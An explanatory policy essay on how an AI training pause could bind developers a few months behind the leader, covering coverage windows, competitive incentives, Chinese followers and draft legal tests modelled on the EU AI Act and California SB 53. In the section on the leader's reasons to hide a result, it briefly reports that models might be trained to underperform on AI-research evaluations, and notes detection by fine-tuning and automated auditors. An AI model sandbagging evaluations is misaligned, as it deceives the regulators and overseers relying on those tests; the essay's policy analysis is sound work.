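# Extending an AI Pause to Developers Close Behind the Leader

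## What it means to bind a developer before it reaches the threshold

An AI pause is a temporary stop on training more capable AI models. A government can order one, or developers can agree to one, usually because someone has discovered that a model can do something dangerous. The pause may bind only the company that built the model, the whole industry, or that company and the few others that will probably build something similar within months. Those others have not yet built anything that would call for a pause, so a regulator who restricts them is relying on a forecast of what they will build.

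Suppose that on 1 January a regulator finds that developer A's newest model can do most of the work of AI research by itself, and orders A to stop training stronger ones. Developer B is 4 months behind A, C is 8 months behind and D is 12, and nobody has found anything wrong with their models. At their present speed, B will match A's model around the start of May, C in September and D the following January. If the order names only A, the other three can keep training stronger models.

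The *threshold* here is a stated level of dangerous capability that calls for a pause once a developer crosses it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes one for AI research in its published safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. Second, the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from extra computing power or other inputs.

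The *trigger* is the official finding that one developer's model has crossed the threshold. That developer is then the *leader*, and any developer that may cross within months is a *follower*. Anthropic has already come close to being the leader in this sense. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced, in a filing for its share sale, that it had met its own AI-research threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had placed that model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain.

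This was a company's assessment of itself, not a regulator's, so it does not count as a trigger. It still weakens one natural objection to binding followers, that a pause should rest on tests and never on predictions, because Anthropic, the nearest real counterpart to A, reached its finding by prediction. However, Anthropic was predicting its own progress from its own data, while a regulator would be predicting B's progress.

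Outsiders can check such a finding, up to a point. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. A regulator who binds followers would face the same difficulty, because B would want to see the proof that A had crossed the threshold, and B is one of the firms from which A most wants to hide it.

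Two measures of time are easy to confuse. The *gap* is the time a follower needs, at its present speed, to reach the capability the leader had at the trigger. B's gap is four months. The *arrival date* is the day a follower would cross the threshold if nobody restricted it. If A's model went well past the threshold, B would cross it before catching up with A, so B's arrival date is earlier than the gap suggests. B could also arrive earlier if it speeds up after the trigger, by buying more chips or by training on the outputs of A's model (a technique called distillation), or later if its next training run disappoints.

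The pause covers any follower expected to reach the threshold within a set period after the trigger, called the *coverage window*. Suppose for simplicity that each follower would reach the threshold as long after the trigger as it is behind the leader. A six-month window then covers only B, a nine-month window also covers C, and the window must be at least a year long to cover D.

The window can fail in two ways. Suppose the regulator picks six months, but the pause on A lasts ten. If C crosses the threshold in month eight, while A is still paused, C is a *missed follower*. Or suppose the regulator stops B, but B's next model turns out weak, so B would not have crossed the threshold within the window anyway. B is then a *wrongly bound firm*. A longer window misses fewer followers but wrongly binds more firms.

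### Testing what a firm has and restricting what it plans

Most rules for dangerous models cover models that already exist. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, put forward in June 2026, is a good example. Its rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), and only at companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Those companies would test their models, publish the results and bring in an independent evaluator. The government could block or deter the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

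On 1 January, the day of the trigger, a rule of this kind would cover B because B is big enough, and evaluators would test its best model. That model would lack the dangerous capability, because B is four months behind, so the rule would block nothing. B would remain unrestricted even though everyone had followed the rule correctly. The model that should worry the regulator would exist that day only as a plan, some reserved computing time and perhaps a training run in progress.

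The best alternative to binding B early is to keep testing it and stop it on the day it crosses the threshold. This needs no forecast and wrongs nobody, but a test can catch only a model that B has already trained. With automated AI research, the danger starts inside the company, well before any release. B could use the model to develop the next one, or thieves could steal it. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, by the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), summarizes a similar point from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that an internal model can go wrong or be stolen as easily as a released one. Testing partway through a training run would reduce the problem, but how much of it remains depends on how far capability can jump between tests.

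*Forward-looking coverage* restricts a developer based on what it plans to train. On 1 January the regulator forbids B from carrying out the training run that, on the best available forecast, would take it past the threshold within the window. B keeps its existing models and continues to sell them. The drawback of acting this early is that the regulator has to judge an unbuilt model from B's own plans and an estimate of what they will produce.

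A blunter way to deal with B is to stop everyone. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes such a measure. Its simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on serving outside customers. Under that rule, nobody needs to estimate when B would reach the threshold. But D stops on the same day as B, a year before D would have reached the threshold, and a regulator who thinks that is excessive would again have to forecast when each developer would get there.

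### From one-company pledges to frontier-wide pacing

Each of the early commitments to pause bound only the company that made it. Senator Bernie Sanders collected several in an August 2026 letter to AI executives, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models outpaced its safety procedures. OpenAI and Meta made comparable promises in 2025 about models that reached a "critical" level. If A and B had each made such a promise, A would stop but B could continue, because B's promise would cover only its own models and none of them would trigger it.

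*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a scheme in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development, and the other developers learn of the failure and pause related work as well. Work resumes only once adequate safety precautions are in place. The paper discusses several ways to hold developers to this, from voluntary participation under public pressure to a legal requirement.

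Of the proposals here, this one answers the question about B most directly, because B has to stop if A fails its evaluation, whatever B's own test results. But B has to stop because it does the same kind of work as A, not because anyone expects it to cross the threshold by a given date. The basic scheme therefore has no coverage window, and a firm two years behind has to pause just as a firm one month behind does, if their work is related.

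An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" brought the idea of slowing the whole frontier to a much wider public on 28 July 2026. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability, with or without a full stop. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives the full text and counts 1,224 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies. They warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Experts who spoke to Nolan added that the companies wanted a neutral arrangement to hold all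 of them to the same rules at the same time.

The signatories did not address followers directly. They wrote of "frontier-wide progress", which must include more firms than the leader, but they gave no test for where the frontier ends. A little under half of the signatures came from Anthropic's staff, many others from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a substantial number from Meta. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, was conspicuously missing. An arrangement that depends on consent would have trouble binding a follower in that position.

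In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 3 September 2026), five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on "all frontier AI laboratories" to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework at once. The laboratories would negotiate the framework jointly, and third parties would be able to verify it independently. The statement does not define a frontier laboratory or mention firms behind the leader. But because the framework would be negotiated, B would have a say in how early a follower must stop, and it could hold out for a short window or none. A regulator with legal authority would not need B's agreement.

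Nine days later Amodei published the first of two essays. In September's, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
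3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. The second step, the one that bears on B, treats "frontier AI companies" as a single group that moves together, with no separate rule for a company about to catch up.

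The November essay, Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further by proposing five principles for legislation. It called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and Amodei believes developers can build it safely. As Parekh (2026) summarises the principles in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, companies would assess the risks each time a frontier model starts training or internal use. Government testers or licensed third parties would examine models and could block internal training as well as releases. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to improve the next one. Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models that lacked matching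 gains in safety and security.

All of this would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. "Near" clearly includes B, and may or may not include D. The power to block a training run is also what an agency needs to bind a developer before it reaches the threshold. This is more consistent with Amodei's rejection of a pause than it may seem, because he objects to stopping AI development in general, while his thresholds would stop particular models. But the principles don't tie one firm's obligations to another's. An agency would judge B's planned model by B's own safeguards, whether or not A had crossed a threshold. If B's safeguards were good and A's were poor, B could train past the threshold while A waited, whereas Alaga and Schuett's scheme would have stopped both.

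OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay on the same day. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that they proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Parekh notes that they named no government role and no means of enforcement. A common ceiling treats leader and follower alike, but it restrains the follower only when the follower reaches it. If A's model is at the ceiling, B can spend its four months catching up.

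### Leader and followers in December 2026

Anthropic is the closest match to developer A. Lotz places it at the forefront of AI development, and it has declared its own AI-research threshold met. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the nearest followers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models. In the essay Constantin covers, Amodei describes the American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart. A regulator would also have to decide where Meta and xAI rank. Chinese developers follow at a greater distance, and an American order would not bind them. A follower may also be less far behind than its products make it seem, since OpenAI, for one, has held a research model more capable than those it was selling.

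## What happens when only the leader pauses

The *frontier* is the most capable model any developer has, whether or not it is on sale. On 1 January that is A's model. Once A stops training, the frontier stands still until either the pause ends and A resumes, or a developer the order doesn't cover catches up with A and trains something better. If followers keep their present speed, the nearest such developer catches up after a time equal to its gap, so the frontier stands still for the length of the pause or that gap, whichever is shorter.

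Suppose the pause lasts six months. If the order names only A, B catches up at the start of May, and the frontier starts advancing again after four months. The last two months of the pause delay only A. If the order also names B, the closest developer it doesn't cover is C, which is eight months behind. The pause ends before C can catch up, so the frontier stays where it is for all six months.

The same calculation for other pauses gives these results, in months of standstill:

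| Length of pause | Order binds A | A and B | A, B and C | A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 months | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 months | 4 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 months | 4 | 8 | 12 | 15 |

A three-month pause doesn't need to cover any of the followers, because it ends before B catches up. A pause that covers only A gains at most four months, however long it lasts. Adding C to a six-month pause on A and B restricts a third company but gains no extra time.

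For a pause to last its full length, the regulator must bind every developer whose gap behind the leader is shorter than the pause, so the coverage window should be at least as long as the pause. If a ten-month pause had only a six-month window, for example, it would not cover C, which would end the standstill in month eight.

The regulator may not know in advance how long a pause will last, because it may have to continue until A's safeguards are good enough. The window then has to grow with the pause. If the regulator decides in month five to extend the pause from six months to ten, it has to bind C on the same day, three months before C would catch up with A.

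Even while the frontier stands still, a second developer can build a dangerous model. If A's model is a month's work beyond the threshold, B will have a dangerous model in April, a month before the frontier moves. The window accounts for this because it is based on arrival dates, and a developer always reaches the threshold by the time it reaches A's level.

### The leader's reasons to hide a result

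When the pause is triggered, A is four months ahead of B. If the order binds only A, a six-month pause leaves it two months behind B. If the order binds both, A keeps its four-month lead over B, but C moves from eight months behind A to two. How much A loses from an honest test result therefore depends heavily on who else has to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* makes the general point that everyone may be safer if all companies slow down together, but a company that slows down alone risks losing.

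A company in A's position can put off the finding by scheduling the decisive test after its next training run, or by testing the model with poor tools and prompts so that it performs below its real ability. AI Futures Project warns that companies might also train their models to underperform on tests of AI research. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the model on research tasks and by having automated auditors review the company's research for signs of such training.

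Those checks would not settle a dispute about what the threshold means. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its AI-research threshold because staff had raised a hard case, in which AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall rate is flat or falling. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold. It concedes in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company that expects B to overtake it could spend months on such a dispute in good faith and keep training throughout. AI Futures Project also worries that by the time everyone agrees a milestone has passed, developers may already have reached more dangerous ones.

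Binding followers would make A more willing to report, but it would also change B's incentives. If a pause binds only A, B gains from a finding against A and has a reason to help the regulator reach one. If the finding also stops B, both companies have an interest in disputing it, and B has a reason to appear further behind than it is. Gaining A's cooperation is probably still worth losing B's help, because most of the evidence about A's model is inside A. But a regulator that binds followers can't rely on rivals to expose the leader, so it would need its own evaluators inside A.

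Companies have sometimes paused alone, though only briefly. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. If rivals are a few months behind, a pause of a few weeks leaves the leader in front, so these cases don't show whether a company would agree to pause alone for six months.

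### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised about rivals

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause did not depend on what other companies did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

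In Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to commit to following the industry recommendations alone.

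An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

1. Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can.
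3. A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

If Anthropic is A, the first promise is of little use while B is free to continue. With B only four months behind, Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that nobody would soon follow. Even if the promise took effect, it would lapse as B closed in, so it would have the same four-month limit as a one-company pause. None of the three situations covers a rival that is both close and careless, and Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations.

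With C eight months away, a legal pause on B might give Anthropic the evidence it needs. Its own promise to delay would then take effect alongside the regulator's order.

The appendix is also relevant to Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its AI-research threshold. Anthropic seems to have volunteered bad news about itself, but this is weak evidence of what a leader would disclose if disclosure meant six months without training. Anthropic uses the same threshold to define "highly capable" models, so under the July text the announcement would have committed it to a delay only if no competitor was close or if its competitors had better safeguards.

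OpenAI's clause about rivals is looser. It appears in the second version of the company's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. The clause, quoted in Fortune (2025), lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Decoder reports a further condition, that overall risk must not increase. OpenAI's clause applies when a rival *releases* a system, whereas Anthropic's depends on what a rival is about to develop. If B used a dangerous model only inside the company to speed up its research, OpenAI's clause would not apply, because B would have released nothing. In May 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach, but the clause may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began a rewrite in August, after its Astra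 model neared a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

Both companies now want a rule that applies to everyone. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of Altman and Brockman's essay, reports that OpenAI argues a lab can lose ground if it holds back alone, and says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the proposal and objects to how it would compare models from different companies.

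### Whether followers keep their speed

The four months in the example assume that B keeps its present speed while A is paused. If B's speed changes, the time it needs to catch up is its gap divided by its new speed, measured as a multiple of its present speed. At half speed, B would need eight months, so it would not catch up during a six-month pause on A alone. At one and a half times its present speed, B would need under three months. If C sped up equally, it would catch up in a little over five months, before the end of a six-month pause binding both A and B. To guard against that much acceleration, the regulator would have to bind every developer up to nine months behind A.

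Followers might slow down when the leader pauses, because they distil its models, borrow its published ideas, hire its staff and copy approaches that it has shown to work. How much the pause reduces this help depends on whether A sells the model that triggered the pause. If A does, B can distil and use it throughout the pause, and loses A's help only after catching up. If A keeps the model internal, B loses that help at once. A pause on training therefore works better with a hold on release. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic adopted such a hold in November 2026, when it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

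However, talent, customers and money may move from A to B. A researcher who wants to train frontier models has a reason to leave a company that isn't allowed to train them. But Amodei says that responsible practices drew many recruits to Anthropic, and that other companies became much more interested in those practices once candidates told them so. This is a chief executive's account of his own company, though, and Anthropic was training at full pace for most of that time.

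If A has released its model, customers have less reason to switch to B at first, because A's model remains the best on the market until B passes it. A can also use its idle computing power to serve more customers. Investors would probably move sooner, because they can fund B in January if they can already see that it will lead in May.

B may also speed up regardless of the pause, because AI is accelerating AI research. Followers may see the kind of speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic. If each follower's speed doubled smoothly over the coming year, B would close its four-month gap in about 3.6 months, C its eight-month gap in about 6.6 months, and D its twelve-month gap in about 9.1 months. The change hardly matters for B, but a ten-month pause that seemed not to need to cover D would now have to include it.

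However, a company that is rushing may not maintain a steady speed. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A follower that hurries to exploit A's pause might lose time in the same way.

The evidence is too thin to say whether American followers would speed up or slow down overall. Google DeepMind and OpenAI do a great deal of original research, so they probably depend on Anthropic less than a company that mainly copies would. A reasonable starting assumption is that they would continue at their present speed, with a margin added to the window in case they accelerate.

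### Followers abroad

An American order cannot bind Chinese developers, so the time they need to catch up limits the length of any domestic pause, however many American companies it covers. AI Futures Project estimates that China is about 4 to 8 months behind in raw capability. If American companies halted, it estimates, China would take about a year to catch up, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. These estimates imply that Chinese developers would progress at one third to two thirds of their present speed.

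Anthropic similarly argues in *2028* (2026) that Chinese labs have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in American export controls on chips and by distilling American models on a large scale. It thinks the US could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing both routes. Anthropic sells some of these American models and campaigns for tighter controls, which is a reason to discount its account somewhat.

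mtslive's *America First* draws the hopeful conclusion. If Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing American models might slow everybody, with no treaty required. The essay's author calls this speculation and notes that Chinese labs have also invented techniques that American labs now use. The missing number is the share of each new Chinese model's ability that comes from public American ones. With a large share, AI Futures Project's year is plausible. If the share is small, the Chinese lag stays near 4 to 8 months, and a six-month pause might outlast it.

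Parrack's argument doesn't depend on that number. The US has about nine times as much computing power as China, and he thinks this advantage is worth more than a few months' lead in research. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On that estimate, research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power, because extra chips allow more experiments and more AI researchers, but the work can't be divided perfectly. The American lab could match its rival's speed with less than a third of its own chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

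Parrack adds that even at equal capability, the US could run about nine times as many AI workers as China, in the economy or in defence. If China had one unit of computing power and the US had nine, and each used half a unit for research, the US would have 8.5 units left and China would have 0.5. The US would then have 17 times as much left as China.

By pacing, however, Parrack means running research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the computing power that labs spend on it. During a full stop, A trains nothing, so its spare chips do not speed up its research, though they would help it recover afterwards. If a Chinese developer were two months ahead when the pause ended, an American lab working 1.9 times as fast would gain 0.9 months every month and catch up in a little over two months. This somewhat overstates how quickly the US would catch up, because a developer in the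 lead would also have better AI researchers.

Parrack considers three objections. The first is that China might pool its computing power while the US could not. That would narrow the US advantage but not remove it. If three American companies shared the nine units equally, each would still have three times as much as a pooled Chinese project, and by the square-root relation its research would be about 1.7 times as fast.

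A more serious objection is that export controls might fail while the US was slowing down. The nine-to-one ratio depends partly on policy. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those figures suggest that China's own factories will not close the gap soon, but they don't include chips that China might buy or smuggle.

The remaining objection is that the US might accidentally lose its lead and let China pull ahead. AI Futures Project answers that the US can speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. The government would have to see the danger in time, but Anthropic reports that Chinese labs seem to be moving towards keeping their best models private. A domestic pause would therefore need good intelligence on foreign developers as well as access to American ones.

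### Whether a domestic pause hands over the lead

Many American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead in AI. Axios cites Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, as one reason for this fear. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he shares it.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks by itself. In its paper on 2028, Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to penetrate critical American infrastructure. A government could field a new military capability within weeks of gaining control of it, so on this view even a few months' lead is valuable. Anthropic also argues that a close race makes companies and governments less willing to take precautions. A pause that shrinks the lead might therefore make the next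 pause harder to obtain.

How much of its lead the US would lose in a pause depends on how fast Chinese developers move during it. If they need a year to close the whole gap, a six-month pause lets them close about half, cutting the American lead from 4–8 months to 2–4 months. That is a substantial loss, but the US is still ahead when the pause ends. If Chinese developers keep their present speed and the lag is only four months, they catch up before the pause ends, and the opponents are right.

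Opponents also assume that the US can keep its AI from being stolen. AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against a foreign state, and that if they race to superhuman AI, China could steal it soon afterwards. Slowing down while improving security might even give the US a larger lead at the capability levels that matter most. Parrack makes the same point, citing RAND's finding that frontier labs are not on course to protect themselves against a state without help. To get this benefit, companies would have to spend the pause on security, which an order to stop training would not by itself make them do.

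AI Futures Project adds that China might follow the American example, since it also wants AI to be safe, and that experience with a domestic pause would help in running an international one. Purely as an example, the group supposes that AI development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that careful regulation could reduce this to 40% while the US stayed ahead of China. Someone who accepts figures close to these will readily give up several months of lead, while someone who puts the risk at 1% may refuse.

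Amodei is closer to this position than his rejection of a pause suggests. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei answers the China objection by saying the US has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei and AI Futures Project both think the US can use some of its lead for safety, but they disagree about whether a complete stop is a sensible way to use it.

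A pause by the leader alone does not automatically hand over the lead. The risk becomes serious when the pause is nearly as long as the nearest foreign developer needs to catch up, and nobody knows that time to within a few months.

### Binding domestic followers when foreign ones stay free

How much stopping B gains depends on how quickly Chinese developers can catch up with A. In the worst case, it gains little. If the nearest Chinese developer is four months behind A and keeps its speed, the frontier moves after four months whether or not the order binds B. If that developer needs six months or more, binding B extends the standstill from four months to six.

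But the speed of Chinese developers depends partly on B. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year assumes that American companies halt together. If A stops and B continues, Chinese developers can distil B's new models and copy or steal its new algorithms, so they have much less reason to slow down. Binding B too is part of why a lag of 4 to 8 months would grow to a year. D's models are twelve months behind A's and weaker than the best Chinese ones, so they matter much less. Chinese developers would learn little from them.

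Extending the pause to B also keeps B from building a second dangerous model that it may not be able to guard. If B crosses the threshold in May, foreign spies will have another target, and one theft could erase the American lead faster than a six-month pause would. The order would also have to protect B's existing models, since B may already have unreleased work worth stealing.

If a foreign developer comes close, the regulator can release A and B together, and both will resume from where they stopped. If the pause had bound only A, B would already have passed A, and the US leader would be a company that never had to satisfy the regulator about its safeguards.

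These benefits end when a foreign developer catches up. AI Futures Project thinks a purely domestic slowdown can gain at most about a year, while an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades. Until such an agreement exists, a regulator has little reason to plan a pause longer than a year, or to include a company as far behind as D unless that company is speeding up.

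## Writing a legal test that looks ahead

To stop B's next training run on 1 January, a regulator needs a rule that can cover B before it has built anything dangerous. The rule could depend on what B intends to do, what B will probably achieve, or both. The samples below use a six-month coverage window and a run of more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold from the European Union's AI Act. A real law might use other figures.

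A *plan test* depends only on intention:

> For six months after a trigger, no developer shall begin or continue a training run in which it intends to use more than 10²⁵ operations.

A *forecast test* depends on the expected result, whatever the size of the run:

> The regulator may prohibit a developer's training run if, within six months of the trigger, the developer would otherwise probably train a model with the capability named in the trigger.

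A *mixed test* starts from the plan but gives the developer a way out:

> A developer that intends to use more than 10²⁵ operations in a training run within six months of a trigger shall not begin or continue that run unless it shows that it will probably not, in that period, train a model with the capability named in the trigger.

Lawyers call this last device a rebuttable presumption. The law assumes that a large planned run will reach the threshold unless the developer proves otherwise.

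The "capability named in the trigger" should be the threshold, such as automating AI research, not the full ability of A's model. If the rule applied only to models that matched A's, B could avoid it by building a slightly weaker model that was still past the threshold.

### Certainty, avoidance and error

Suppose B, C and D each plan a run of more than 10²⁵ operations for the spring. The plan test stops all three, although only B would have crossed within six months, so C and D are wrongly bound firms. The forecast test stops only B, if the forecast is right. The mixed test stops all three at first. D should then easily show that it will not cross by July. C is due to cross in September, only two months later, and might fail to show this if the regulator thinks it is speeding up.

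Under the plan test, B's managers would know on the day of the trigger whether the pause covered them, because they could compare the rule with their own training schedule. Under the forecast test, they would have to wait for the regulator's forecast, which might change with the next benchmark result. California's law on frontier AI, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), contains sensible criteria for judging both tests. It requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must aim for definitions that let developers tell before training whether the law covers them, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. A forecast test does badly on all three aims. A plan test does well on the first two, and outsiders could verify it if they had access to computing contracts and training records.

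But a plan test is easy to avoid. B could split one large run into several small ones, or keep training an old model instead of starting a new one. SB 53 closes part of this gap by counting the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Even a cumulative count misses a developer that reaches the capability threshold with few operations, for example by distilling A's model. As training methods improve, developers can get the same capability from fewer operations, so the regulator would have to keep lowering the limit on operations. Each reduction would bind more firms that pose no danger.

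B could avoid meeting the forecast test by looking weak. The regulator has to prove its forecast, and every benchmark result B withholds makes that harder. Under the mixed test, withholding results hurts B, because B needs evidence to rebut the presumption. This is the best reason to prefer the mixed test, since B holds most of the useful evidence about its next model.

Under the mixed test, a small company without forecasting staff may be unable to prove that it is a year away, even if it is. The mixed test also misses the same low-compute followers as the plan test, because its presumption applies only to developers that plan a large run. A legislature could cover these followers by keeping the forecast test as a backup for developers that plan no large run but seem likely to cross the threshold anyway.

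### Planned training in existing AI rules

Parts of this wording already exist in law. Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a company that provides a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition for "high-impact capabilities" or "it becomes known that it will be met". The duty to notify can therefore begin before the model exists. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations in total.

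The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a provider should know this in advance. Developers plan large runs and set aside computing power for them, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run begins. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the provider reports it to two significant figures and describes its method. If the estimate falls short, the provider tracks its actual and expected use throughout training. The Commission expects a provider to give notice before training ends if it "can reasonably foresee" that it is reasonably likely to meet the condition. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

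This, together with the right to rebut the presumption, comes close to a mixed test. A provider may argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The provider carries the burden of proof and may rely on forecast benchmark results, such as those from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller models to larger ones. It succeeds in disputing the model's capabilities only if its arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

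Three details of the Commission's approach would suit a pause. A provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments, so B could not use a weak rebuttal to gain time to finish a run. A provider whose arguments succeed must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, as they would if C avoided the pause and then bought many chips. The Commission also does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. Under a pause law with the same rule, B's safeguards might help it resume training, but they would not show that its model would fall short of the threshold.

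Other parts of the Act would not suit a pause law. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission treats this as a level that rises over time. If a pause law used the same definition and a missed follower trained a better model than A's, another developer could reach A's January level without counting as among the most advanced. That level would be just as dangerous as before, so a pause law should fix the level on the day of the trigger. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A pause law with the same exclusion could miss a model that B used only to speed up its own research.

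SB 53 imposes its duties on any "frontier developer", a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A model qualifies if the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use" to train it exceeds 10²⁶ operations. Intention affects only the size of the run, so the person must already have started training. If B had never trained a model that large and planned to begin in February, the definition would not cover it on 1 January.

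California's legislators made this choice partly to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. They also wrote in the law's opening findings that such companies might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need further legislation. These companies are not quite like the followers in a pause, since B may be large and only four months behind, but the legislators did recognize that a company behind the frontier may not always be safe.

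In September 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed a rule that looked further ahead. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have applied to any covered person who "plans, within six months, to engage in" a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. The wording leaves some doubt about whether "within six months" refers to the planning or the training, but an example in the proposal shows that it refers to the training. In that example, a notice due on 15 April had to list everything planned up to 15 October.

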